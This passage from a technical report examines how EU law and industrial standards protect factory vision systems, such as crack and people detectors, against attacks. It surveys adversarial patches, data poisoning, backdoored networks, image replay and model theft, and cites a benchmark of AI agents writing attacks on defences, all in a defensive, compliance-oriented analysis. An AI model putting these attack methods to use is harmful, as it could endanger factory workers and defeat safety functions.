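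| IEEE 3129 | Standard, 2023 | Common corruptions and adversarial attacks | None in the published summary |

A buyer can learn little from a supplier's statement that it tested a camera "in accordance with ISO/IEC 24029-2" without also knowing the domain of inputs tested, the property checked and the size of the image changes covered. For example, a proof that covers only brightness changes of a tenth of a level could follow the standard's method and still be useless in a factory.

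### Automated attacks and proposed audits

Good attack tests take skilled people a lot of time, so it makes sense to automate them. Talluri's AUTO-ART is an open-source program with more than 50 attacks. It first runs quick checks, including one for gradient masking, and then uses the results to choose stronger attacks. It also measures the size of changes to an image in several ways, since a model that resists small changes to every pixel may fail when a few pixels change a lot. On leading defended models, Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across these measures.

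The quick checks provide less assurance than their reported results suggest. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations flagged for gradient masking had it, but that figure excludes the masked models that the program failed to flag, which would pass by mistake. The fast screening score ranked models much as AutoAttack did, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.81 means that the two methods order about one pair of models in ten differently. All of these results come from CIFAR-10, so the program's performance on an anomaly detector is still unknown. The program can also label its output with clauses of the EU AI Act, which saves paperwork but doesn't make the tests stronger.

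AI agents may eventually write adaptive attacks. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri reviews, the best agent broke 75% of defences presented as tidy exercises but only 13% of those in real research code. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures are probably too low for current ones. Attackers can use the same agents, so tests based on the assumption that attackers lack the skill for adaptive attacks will become outdated.

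An audit is broader than a test because the auditor judges whether all the evidence together supports a stated claim. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) sets out what an audit method should cover. The researchers drew 43 requirements from 74 earlier studies and asked 128 practitioners to rate them. About 81% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". These ratings are evidence that practitioners find the list sensible, but they don't show whether an audit based on it catches weak systems. Owotogbe and colleagues say that nobody has yet evaluated the requirements in real audits.

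Their most useful idea for a factory is probably that a claim must be precise, naming the system, the acceptable behaviour, the conditions and the criterion for a pass. For the casting line, a claim could read: "With model version 12 and a threshold of 0.50, the station misses at most 0.1% of cracked castings, with 95% confidence, while lamp brightness stays within 20% of normal." An auditor can check that with 3,000 castings and a light meter, and a buyer can see that it doesn't cover attacks. A claim about attacks would also have to state what the attacker knows, what they can change and by how much, and which adaptive attacks the tester tried.

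Owotogbe and colleagues also distinguish between auditors who can only query a system, those who can inspect the model's internals, and those who also see code, data and development records. Only the last group has much chance of finding out where the training images came from. The practitioners' comments led to a 44th requirement, on external components and the supply chain, which would cover the downloaded networks inside most anomaly detectors. It is the only requirement without ratings because it was added after the survey.

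## Which laws require protection of a factory vision system?

These test standards are voluntary, and in the EU the legal duties depend mostly on what a camera does. Suppose a robot cell has two cameras. One checks finished plastic covers and rejects scratched ones. The other watches the floor and stops the robot when a person approaches. The cameras could be the same type and run similar networks, and the same attacks could work on both.

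Three EU laws are relevant to factory vision systems. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. The Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023) covers the safety of machines. The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a network or another device. The Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026) changed the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation when it came into force on 27 July 2026.

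### A scratched cover and a person near a robot

According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an AI system in a machine is high-risk under the AI Act if it meets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself, and the law covering that product must require an assessment by an outside body.

The scratch camera does not meet the first condition. Under a paragraph added by the Omnibus, AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control is not a safety component. A company can therefore sell a scratch detector without breaching the AI Act, even if a one-step FGSM attack defeats it.

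A camera that checks brake discs for cracks is probably outside the high-risk rules, though this case is less obvious. The next new paragraph makes an AI system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and a missed crack could kill a driver. But the Act defines a safety component as part of a product or of an AI system, and the camera is part of the inspection station, not of the disc. A missed crack endangers nobody at the station. The same reasoning would apply to a camera that inspects baby soothers. The disc's manufacturer is still responsible for selling a dangerous disc, but that duty doesn't specify how to protect the camera.

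The people detector meets the first condition. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French body that follows workplace risks, gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of AI that affects safety. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) likewise include collision detection in machinery among their examples of safety components, according to datalawgy's *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

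The second condition depends on two lists in Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. Their manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Part B includes all protective devices that detect people. The manufacturer can assess these itself if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements for that kind of device. Otherwise it needs a notified body too.

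A detector that keeps learning in the plant clearly belongs in Part A. A network whose weights don't change after delivery is harder to place, because the Regulation's main list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". A manufacturer could argue that such a network belongs only in Part B, and that an optional outside assessment is not a required one. The amended AI Act gives some support to the view that a product can be high-risk even if its manufacturer may self-assess. For other products, it provides that high-risk status doesn't remove an existing option to self-assess. Whether the network is high-risk matters because the AI requirements that the EU plans for machinery will cover only high-risk systems.

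| | Scratch camera | People detector |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Doesn't apply | Applies only through future machinery rules, if the system is high-risk |
| Machinery Regulation, protection against corruption | Applies only where an attack could injure somebody | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Notified body | Not for the vision model | Required if "self-evolving"; otherwise only if harmonised standards don't cover everything |
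| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies if the camera connects to a network or device | Applies on the same terms |

### What Article 15(5) requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts eight requirements in it. Paragraph 5, which *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, concerns deliberate attacks. A high-risk system has to withstand unauthorised outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it works or what it outputs. The technical protection has to suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, it has to include measures to prevent, detect and deal with:

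- data poisoning;
- model poisoning, in the sense of manipulated "pre-trained components used in training";
- adversarial examples;
- attacks on confidentiality, such as attempts to extract training data;
- "model flaws".

This is unusually specific for a law, and it covers most of the attacks on models described so far. The scope of a draft standard, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, repeats the list almost word for word. But the law doesn't specify a perturbation budget, attack method or maximum success rate. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, has to decide what is appropriate and defend that choice.

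*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) criticises the term "model flaws" because it has no established meaning in machine learning. It could mean programming errors or any property that an attacker can exploit, and the paper argues for the second, broader reading. That reading could matter to a factory that buys a finished model with a backdoor and uses it unchanged. Because the model is not a pre-trained component used in training, the backdoor might count only as a model flaw.

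The required level of protection is also unclear. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, whereas paragraph 5 requires only that they be "resilient" against attacks. Read literally, the Act sets a stricter standard for errors caused by evening light than for PGD attacks. The paper suggests this is because providers have more control over faults than over attackers. It also notes that complex models can't resist every attack, and that the Act permits some remaining risk if it is acceptable.

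The Act is also criticised for mentioning organisational measures for robustness but listing only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Some of the cheapest protection against poisoning is organisational, such as barring whoever labels an image from approving it for training. The Act partly closes this gap by requiring companies that use high-risk systems to take organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions, but this helps only if the instructions cover such protections.

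The paper also points out that the Act regulates whole systems, while most robustness research tests models. It argues that a provider should assess each component separately and then combine the results. This suits a vision system because an intruder can raise the threshold or replace the input without defeating the model. A recital (an explanatory passage) reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu supports this broader view, since it also mentions weaknesses in the underlying computer infrastructure.

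The AI Act treats failures caused by deliberate attacks as cybersecurity problems and failures with accidental causes as robustness problems, but a plant often can't tell which kind it has. The EU's Cybersecurity Act, which sets up certification schemes, covers both under cybersecurity, and a certificate under it can count as proof of compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act.

Paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised third parties", but contractors and labelling staff usually have permission to handle the data they might poison. A court could decide that their permission doesn't extend to sabotage, which seems the sensible reading. A manufacturer that assumed the phrase excludes these people would overlook some of its most plausible attackers.

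### How machinery left the AI Act's main rules

Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as toys and lifts. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to products under Section B, including the classification rule and a provision on testing in real conditions, so the requirements on data, robustness and cybersecurity have to come from the product law.

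The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so Article 15 will not apply directly to the people detector, even if the detector is high-risk. Instead, the European Commission must amend the Machinery Regulation by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects. The act must add safety requirements that reflect the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 15. It must also reflect the rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

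The new requirements in the delegated act have to apply by 2 August 2028. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), gives this as the latest date for adopting the act, but adoption has to come earlier. Parliament and the Council have two months to object and can extend that by another two, so the Commission would have to adopt the act by early April 2028 to leave time for the full period. Manufacturers would need it much earlier to redesign a product.

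Manufacturers may also follow the AI Act's harmonised standards on high-risk AI until the EU has such standards under the Machinery Regulation. A system that complies is presumed to conform with the machinery requirements on high-risk AI. This right starts on 20 January 2027, when the article that contains it begins to apply, but it has no effect until the Official Journal cites a relevant AI Act standard. The specific machinery requirements on high-risk AI also won't exist until the delegated act adds them, so before that it is hard to say what the system would be presumed to conform with.

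Until the new standards are available, manufacturers still have to assess risks on the basis of current technical standards, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). To avoid liability, the firm adds, they should also take account of the state of science and technology, which presumably includes published attacks on similar detectors.

### Was the move a good idea?

The EU's main argument for the change was that requirements could overlap. For example, a robot with a people detector could have come under two sets of requirements for the same function. EUROGIP expects that manufacturers won't have to assess the AI component under one law and the complete machine under the other. A single set of rules could also suit machinery better, since safety engineers already assess a camera together with the brakes and controls that stop the machine.

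VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, argued during the negotiations that moving machinery to Section B could reduce bureaucracy, but that new provisions had made the plan too complicated. It preferred the original rules to a halfway solution. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the German workplace safety and standards commission KAN, describes the move as a late proposal that was disputed for a long time. Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws to Section B, according to Cuatrecasas, but the final text moved only machinery.

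The trade union federation industriAll Europe called the deal "a dangerous turning point" for workers who operate machinery, and expects weaker and less consistent protection. It argued in a letter to the Parliament's negotiator that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work, and in a later statement it asked for evidence of a disproportionate burden. The argument about duplicate work is well founded, because the Omnibus itself describes three provisions of the AI Act that let companies combine their risk and quality procedures, and keeps them for Section A products. Overlap alone therefore doesn't explain why machinery had to move.

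The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) made a more detailed case in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, published by Social Europe. It describes a forklift that doesn't brake because its AI fails to recognise a worker, with no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the model was at fault. The ETUC objects to a "two-year limbo" until August 2028 and argues that standards can't create protection that the law doesn't guarantee.

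Machinery is in limbo, but the move to Section B didn't cause it. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements for products that stayed in Section A to 2 August 2028, so machinery would have had no Article 15 protection before then either. The stronger objection to the move is that on that date the requirements start automatically for Section A products such as lifts, but start for robots only if the Commission has finished its work. The requirements for robots may also be weaker, because they only have to "reflect" the originals, not copy them.

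The ETUC also fears that a narrower definition of a safety component could exclude AI-supported braking. The adopted wording doesn't seem to do that, since it covers both components meant to prevent risks to people and components whose failure endangers them. The record that the ETUC's forklift driver lacks is a better example of a gap, as the machinery rules show.

### What the Machinery Regulation adds

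The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Two sections of its Annex III deal with sabotage, and both apply regardless of the AI Act's classification.

Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to a machine doesn't create a hazard. The manufacturer has to identify the software and data that are critical for safety and protect them adequately against accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine has to show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not.

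The section clearly covers the people detector's model file, detection threshold and settings. An intruder who raised the threshold would have to overcome the protection and would leave a trace. It is less clear whether the section covers training images on the manufacturer's server, because it concerns the design of the machine. An adversarial patch on a worker's jacket corrupts neither software nor stored data.

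The patch fits better under Section 1.2.1, which requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that lead to a hazard. An attack on a people detector seems to qualify, since an attack can be foreseeable before the first victim and Jia and colleagues used a printed patch in 2022 to make a robot close its gripper on a hand. A manufacturer could argue otherwise because Tuovinen and Halunen found no confirmed attack on a factory vision model. Under the Regulation, however, if the state of the art puts a goal out of reach, the manufacturer has to get as close as it can. That provision will probably matter a lot, given the defences available today.

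Section 1.2.1 is also relevant to poisoning through retraining, because it prohibits changes to settings or rules, by the machine or its operators, that could lead to a hazard, including during a learning phase. A people detector that gradually learned to ignore people in blue overalls would breach this requirement. A plant that substantially changes a machine can become its legal manufacturer, but a change counts as substantial only if it is unplanned, affects safety and requires new guards, protective devices or structural measures. Many retraining runs would not meet this definition.

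The Regulation requires logs of interventions and safety software versions to remain available for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems with some autonomy, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for one year. These requirements partly answer the ETUC's complaint that machinery law has no equivalent AI-specific duties. But the records serve only to prove compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request, so the forklift driver would have no right to see them under these provisions. The one-year rule also doesn't apply to the braking model if it doesn't count as self-evolving.

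These rules do little to protect the scratch camera. Its station is machinery because it has a moving reject gate, so an attacker must not be able to use the camera connection to make the gate crush someone's fingers. The Regulation doesn't protect against an attack that only gets scratched covers past the model, because that creates no hazard. A draft standard, prEN 50742, is meant to help manufacturers meet the rules on corruption.

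### Connected cameras under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, treats the two cameras alike because it applies to nearly all hardware and software with a data connection. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer has to assess the cybersecurity risks of its product and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Depending on that assessment, the product also needs:

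- secure default settings;
- protection against unauthorised access, for example by authentication;
- encryption of relevant data and protection of data, commands and settings against manipulation;
- a record of security-relevant activity.

The manufacturer must also list the software components, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates during a support period. That period is at least five years, unless the product will be in use for less time.

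These duties address the weaknesses found in industrial cameras more directly than the AI Act does. Cognex would have to fix the published flaws in the affected cameras before selling new units in the EU. Manufacturers will also find it hard to justify GigE Vision cameras that accept settings from unknown senders, although they might argue that their risk assessments assume an isolated network. Cameras sold before the December 2027 date are exempt from the main duties unless substantially modified, so a plant could run insecure cameras for many years afterwards.

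The duty to report started on 11 September 2026 and also covers older cameras. Once a manufacturer learns that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It has to report severe security incidents on the same timetable. The Cognex flaws would not have triggered this duty when CISA published them, because CISA knew of no public exploitation.

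It is an open question whether a model's weakness to adversarial examples is a "known exploitable vulnerability". The Act counts a vulnerability as exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively under practical conditions. Weakness to a printed patch that reliably hides a person might qualify, but weakness to a two-level pixel change that nobody can insert into the camera's data probably would not. Authorities are unlikely to adopt a very broad reading, because it would ban almost every neural network from sale.

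Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfies the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act. This shortcut is limited because one condition is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Machinery is now in Section B, so the shortcut doesn't apply to it directly.

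These duties fall mainly on the companies that make or supply equipment, but a factory that builds a station for its own use counts as a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. Larger plants in some industries, such as vehicles, machinery and electronics, also have to manage cybersecurity risks under the EU's NIS 2 Directive. NIS 2 is the law most likely to require protection of the network around the scratch camera, though it doesn't set a robustness requirement for the model.

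### Dates

| Date | Law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | Omnibus | Machinery moves to Section B; the new definition of a safety component applies |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 20 October 2026 | Machinery Regulation | Deadline for member states to notify the Commission of their penalties |
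| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Rules on corruption, control systems and assessment; interim right to use AI Act standards |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as AI that evaluates workers |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | All remaining duties |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act and Machinery Regulation | Article 15 for products in Section A; deadline for the delegated act to apply to machinery |

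The December 2027 date for listed uses would apply to the scratch camera only if a plant also used it for one of them, such as judging how carefully individual workers handle the covers.

### The United States, China and Japan

The United States, Japan and China do not appear to have binding rules that mention poisoning or adversarial examples for factory vision systems. In the United States, federal workplace rules require employers to guard dangerous machines, and the IoT Cybersecurity Improvement Act of 2020 sets security conditions only for connected devices that federal agencies buy or use. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties for companies, but the country's workplace safety rules require employers to protect people from moving robots. China's 2021 rules on network products require manufacturers to report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it.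 They are stricter than the EU's rules in that they cover vulnerabilities nobody has exploited.

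## What do machinery and industrial control standards cover?

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to protect machines against corruption but lets them choose the technical measures. A draft European standard, prEN 50742, sets out such measures. Many of them come from IEC 62443, an older series of standards on the security of industrial control systems.

### Zones, conduits and security levels

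The IEC publishes IEC 62443 jointly with the International Society of Automation (ISA). The IEC and ISA editions have identical technical content, according to ISASecure's *Quick Start Guide*. The series divides a control system into zones and conduits, as Cisco's *ISA/IEC-62443-3-3* explains. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security needs, and a conduit is a link between zones.

On the casting line, the camera and the vision computer could form one zone, the PLC and the reject gate another, and the server with the training images a third. If a firewall between the vision computer and the PLC lets through only verdicts, an intruder who has taken over the camera can't reprogram the PLC. But the intruder can still feed the model a false picture, and the firewall will let the wrong verdict through like any other.

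Each zone has a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 is meant to protect against accidental misuse, level 2 against deliberate attacks by simple means, level 3 against attackers who know control systems, and level 4 against attackers with extensive resources, such as states. If a camera can't meet the level its zone requires, the plant may add compensating measures around it. For example, Balluff advises putting its cameras on an isolated network behind a firewall.

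Security levels reveal little about the vision model. A draft amendment, iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, defines a security level as a set of measures that supports a degree of risk reduction. The measures concern accounts, software, data and networks, so a camera at level 4 could be as easy to fool with a printed patch as one at level 1.

### A camera, its computer and its controller

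Part 4-1 of the series covers how a company develops a product. BSI, the British standards body, lists the steps as security requirements, secure design and coding, testing, defect handling, patching and the end of the product's life. Part 4-1 also requires the developer to manage the risks of components from outside suppliers, which could include a downloaded neural network. A careful developer would add poisoned downloads and adversarial patches to the list of threats and test for them, but someone unaware of these attacks could probably follow the process without considering either.

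Part 4-1 applies to the developer and maintainer of a product, but not to the integrator or user. This distinction is hard to apply to machine learning. A plant that retrains a purchased model on its own castings is developing part of the product, but it would normally think of itself as a user.

Part 4-2 sets technical requirements for components. DIN, the German standards body, lists four types: embedded devices, network components, host components and software applications. A smart camera or a PLC is an embedded device, the vision computer is a host, and the inspection program is a software application. The requirements fall into seven groups, and the table gives an example of each for the casting line.

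| Group | Example | Attack it hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication | The camera checks which person or program is connecting | Settings sent by an unknown device |
| Use control | The camera itself enforces each user's rights | A threshold raised by someone without permission |
| System integrity | Devices check messages, software and settings | Images altered on the network; a swapped model file |
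| Data confidentiality | The computer encrypts the stored model | Theft of the model for a white-box attack |
| Restricted data flow | The camera network is separate from the office network | An intruder who arrives through an office computer |
| Timely response to events | Security staff can read the logs | Tampering that nobody notices |
| Resource availability | The camera withstands a flood of traffic | A blocked image stream |

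Several of the Cognex flaws are failures of this kind. For example, the Windows program enforces a restriction that the camera doesn't, which is a failure of use control.

The integrity group includes an "input validation" requirement, which in practice concerns malformed data rather than adversarial examples. The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), a project that maintains open-source industrial software, describes how an outside assessor tested this requirement. The assessor used fuzzing, which sends a system many irregular inputs, on four basic network protocols, and the software passed. An image with every pixel changed by two brightness levels would also pass a check for malformed data, because its size, format and pixel values are all valid.

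The European standards bodies are amending both parts to support the Cyber Resilience Act. The draft for part 4-2 adds acceptance criteria and an evaluation method, which should make results from different laboratories easier to compare. The formal comment period on that draft closed on 5 June 2026, and iTeh Standards lists publication for August 2027, four months before the Act's main duties begin. The amendment to part 4-1 strengthens the rules on documenting a product's intended use and its "security context", according to CEN-CENELEC (2025). The security context is the protection that a product's surroundings provide. The maker of an unprotected camera would therefore have to state that its design assumes an isolated network, and a buyer could check whether the plant has one.

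Neither amendment would give a presumption of conformity with the Cyber Resilience Act until the Official Journal cites the amendment. The first standard written for the Act came out on 18 November 2026, but it contains only general principles. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that standards for particular kinds of product are still to come.

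### How prEN 50742 sets the level of protection

The draft comes from a committee of CENELEC, which writes Europe's electrical standards. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025) gives 27 February 2026 as the end of the enquiry. A revised text was in its final vote in October 2026, according to *Planned standard for protection against corruption*, by the consultancy IBF Solutions. The European Commission had set a deadline of 20 January 2026 for the most urgent machinery standards, a year before the Regulation's start date. Even if the vote succeeds, manufacturers will have little time to use the standard before the Regulation applies.

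The enquiry text, whose main clauses appear in iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers hardware, software and data that could affect a machine's safety. It excludes machinery installed before the standard's publication and doesn't address the role of the user. The designer works in this order:

1. Identify the machine's hazards in an ordinary risk assessment. The draft assumes that an attack can't create a new hazard and can only defeat the protection against an existing one.
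2. Assess the threats to that protection, and describe the security context.
3. Remove vulnerabilities that could lead to a hazard, for example by disabling an unused interface.
4. Reduce the ones that remain, for example by requiring a login.
5. Tell the user about anything left over, such as a connection that is safe only on a trusted network.

In step 2, the designer considers how likely an attempted attack is to succeed and how severe the harm would be. The designer isn't allowed to consider how likely somebody is to attempt an attack, because nobody can predict that. A manufacturer following the draft therefore couldn't dismiss attacks on a people detector on the grounds that researchers have found no confirmed attack on a factory vision model.

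The designer uses both to give each safety function a safety-related security level (SRSL) from 0 to 3. SRSL0 is for completely isolated safety systems and has no specific requirements. Under the draft, even temporarily connected equipment counts as a connection, so isolation is harder to claim if a contractor plugs in a laptop. The table shows some of the requirements for the other levels.

| Item | SRSL1 | SRSL2 | SRSL3 |
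|---|---|---|---|
| Software and safety settings | Check at start-up | Check at start-up and periodically | Cryptographic check at start-up and periodically |
| Messages | Verify integrity | Verify integrity | Cryptographic protocol that rejects altered or replayed messages |
| Input data | Check against set limits | Also check format, syntax and meaning | Strict checks that take account of context |
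| Origin of new software | No check | Verify at installation | Verify with signatures or an equivalent at installation |

Only SRSL3 explicitly requires protection against an intruder replaying pictures of an empty floor to a people detector. At the two lower levels, a checksum without a secret key might meet the draft's requirements, but it wouldn't stop a capable intruder. A manufacturer that rates the camera link too low could therefore comply and still leave the detector open to replay.

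Security measures also must not weaken the safety function, for example by slowing it down. Machine designers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. At that speed, a person covers 8 cm while the system spends 50 milliseconds checking an image, so the machine has to begin stopping when the person is at least 8 cm further away.

This graded method is called Approach A. Under Approach B, manufacturers instead follow part 4-1 of IEC 62443 and a list of requirements from the same standard. The two approaches don't seem equivalent for the most exposed machines, although IBF Solutions describes them that way. Approach A becomes stricter as the risk rises, whereas the list in Approach B is the same for every machine. Most items on the list are at security level 2, and it leaves out the session integrity requirement, which deals with hijacked connections.

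Approach B also has no confidentiality requirements, and neither do the SRSL measures in Approach A. This is reasonable for a guard switch, because reading its signal harms nobody. But an attacker who copies a people detector's model file gains white-box access and can design an adversarial patch against the detector away from the site.

### Does an altered scene or a poisoned model count as corruption?

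The draft defines corruption as an "accidental or illegitimate modification of machinery data" that could lead to a hazard. Its requirements don't mention AI or training data, so whether they cover attacks on vision models depends on what counts as modifying machinery data.

**A patch on a worker's jacket** doesn't seem to count, because the camera records the jacket correctly and nobody has changed the image, the model or the settings. The committee seems to have had malformed messages in mind when it wrote the context-aware checks at SRSL3, since they sit beside requirements on syntax, limits and protocols, though one could argue that the checks should also reject a misleading picture. The "optical link" that the draft lists among the connections that must not lead to hazards is almost certainly a data link, such as a glass fibre, and not the camera's view of the floor.

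**A picture altered between the camera and the computer** does count, because the attacker has modified data in transit.

**Interference with the sensor** falls between these cases. The attack changes a voltage before the camera turns it into data. However, the draft's list of connections includes power supply wires, which *CamPI* used to put stripes in a camera's images. A manufacturer that took the list literally would have to consider that attack, but the committee may have been thinking only of power cables that also carry data.

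**Replacing a model file on the machine** is clearly corruption. At SRSL1 and above, the machine must verify the integrity of its software and require permission for changes. It must also log changes to safety software, as the Regulation requires.

**A model poisoned before delivery** is harder to fit under the draft's requirements. The draft covers risks during development, so a manufacturer could treat the training images as data that need protection. But the measures in Approach A mostly protect the finished machine, and a manufacturer that unknowingly trained on poisoned images would sign the poisoned model. Approach B addresses this somewhat better because part 4-1 applies to the manufacturer's development process and outside components.

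An attacker could also get past the checks by poisoning the data used to retrain the model in the plant. If the system adds images it has accepted to its training data and an authorised program installs the new model, every step is permitted and the log shows a legitimate update.

The draft's omission of AI may be deliberate. The European Commission's request for machinery standards lists the safety of self-evolving systems separately from protection against corruption, so the committee may have left learning systems to other standards. IBF Solutions reports that the draft's worked examples are a packaging machine and a radio-controlled loading crane, with more being prepared for later versions. A camera that detects people would be a useful addition. The Commission also plans a guide to the Regulation by January 2027. According to Stein and Sonnenburg (2025), one of its five working groups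 deals with corruption, and the guide could settle whether a misleading scene counts as corruption.

### Standards for faults that nobody chose

Functional safety deals with control systems whose failure could injure somebody. ISO 13849-1, last revised in 2023, rates these systems from performance level a to e. At level d, which is common for robots, a safety function must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

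That figure makes sense for random faults such as a worn relay. A fault that occurs once in a million hours is unlikely to coincide with someone entering the robot cell, but an attacker can cause the failure at that moment.

Redundancy has a similar problem. Suppose each of two people detectors misses one person in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same person once in a million. Safety engineers know that errors are seldom fully independent, so they assume that a share β of failures affects both channels at once:

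P(both miss) ≈ ((1 − β) · p)² + β · p

With p = 0.001 and β = 2%, a value that ISO 13849-1 uses for hardware, the probability that both detectors miss a person is about one in 48,000. The formula describes shared causes that occur by chance, such as heat or a voltage surge. If a person wears a patch that works on both detectors, the probability that both miss them could be close to 1, whatever the average value of p.

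Functional safety also deals with systematic errors, such as a bug that gives the same wrong result whenever the same conditions occur. An adversarial example is similar because it can fool a model every time. Engineers reduce bugs through clear specifications, reviews and tests, and correct the ones they find. But nobody can list all the images that a neural network gets wrong, and retraining it on some of them leaves others that it still gets wrong.

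Safety standards cover some deliberate interference. ISO 14119, on interlocked guards, includes measures against workers who bypass a guard to save time, for example by taping down a switch. That is much simpler than optimising a pattern against a copy of a vision model. ISO 13849-1 requires protection against unauthorised changes to safety settings, such as a password, but otherwise leaves security measures to other documents. IEC TS 63074, from 2023, covers security threats to safety-related control systems.

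### Cameras that protect people

The IEC 61496 series covers equipment that detects people without touching them, such as light curtains and laser scanners. Two technical specifications from 2022 deal with cameras. Part 4-2 is for cameras that watch a known reference pattern and react when something hides it. Part 4-3 is for stereo cameras, which measure distance by comparing two views. Both specifications include tests with standard objects and with interfering light.

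These tests suit the methods they were designed for. A patch on a jacket wouldn't restore a reference pattern that the wearer's body hides, unless the patch copied the pattern. Stereo cameras can make errors on repetitive patterns, but they don't depend on recognising a person. But a neural network that learned from photographs what people look like could detect every standard test object and still miss a person wearing an adversarial patch. One sensible design therefore lets a conventional protective device stop the machine and uses the network only for extra tasks, such as slowing the machine early.

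ISO and the IEC have begun to address AI in safety functions. Their 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, discusses adversarial attacks but, as a report, contains no requirements. ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to add requirements, guidance and examples in three parts. All three were still drafts in 2025, and a manufacturer can't rely on a draft as proof that a detector resists attacks.

### Official guidance and the camera industry

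In December 2025, CISA and Australia's cyber security agency, with partner agencies in other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to learn the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and a safe fallback. It warns that attackers could manipulate an AI system's data or model.

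This advice is broader than IEC 62443 because it covers the model as well as the devices around it. But it is voluntary, and it includes no method for testing a camera against an adversarial patch. Its most useful suggestion for a factory may be to consider whether the task needs AI at all, since a light curtain doesn't use a neural network that an attacker could fool.

Machine vision trade bodies have so far added little on security. A3's list of changes to GigE Vision includes nothing about it, and the European Machine Vision Association's EMVA 1288 standard covers how to measure camera properties such as noise and sensitivity, but not resistance to attack.

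### Coverage by type of attack

In the table, "required" means that a manufacturer can't claim conformity without a relevant measure, though how strong it must be depends on the chosen level. Only IEC 62443 applies to the camera that looks for scratches, because prEN 50742 and the functional safety standards are about preventing injuries. The entries for prEN 50742 are based on the enquiry text.

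| Attack | IEC 62443 | prEN 50742 | Functional safety standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed threshold, recipe or model file | Required | Required from SRSL1 | Partly covered: protection of safety settings |
| Altered images on the network | Required | Required from SRSL1, but weak below SRSL3 | Partly covered: accidental errors only |
| Replayed images | Partly covered: depends on the level and the connection | Required at SRSL3 | Partly covered: accidental repetition only |
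| Blocked image stream | Required | Partly covered: explicit only in Approach B | Required: loss of the signal must lead to a safe state |
| Adversarial patch or misleading light | Not addressed | Not addressed | Partly covered: ordinary light interference only |
| Interference with the sensor or power cable | Not addressed | Partly covered: power wires count as a connection | Partly covered: ordinary electrical interference only |
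| Poisoned training images | Partly covered: secure development | Partly covered: mainly in Approach B | Not addressed as an attack |
| Backdoor in a downloaded network | Partly covered: checks on outside components | Partly covered: mainly in Approach B | Not addressed as an attack |
| Theft of the model for a white-box attack | Required | Not addressed | Not addressed |

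## What do the AI security standards require?

Machinery standards mostly leave out printed patches and poisoned models, but these attacks are the main subject of prEN 18282, a draft standard written for the AI Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC published it in May 2026. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is meant to help providers of high-risk AI systems comply with Article 15(5), the Act's paragraph on deliberate attacks. It can also apply to other AI systems, so the maker of a scratch-detection camera could follow it voluntarily.

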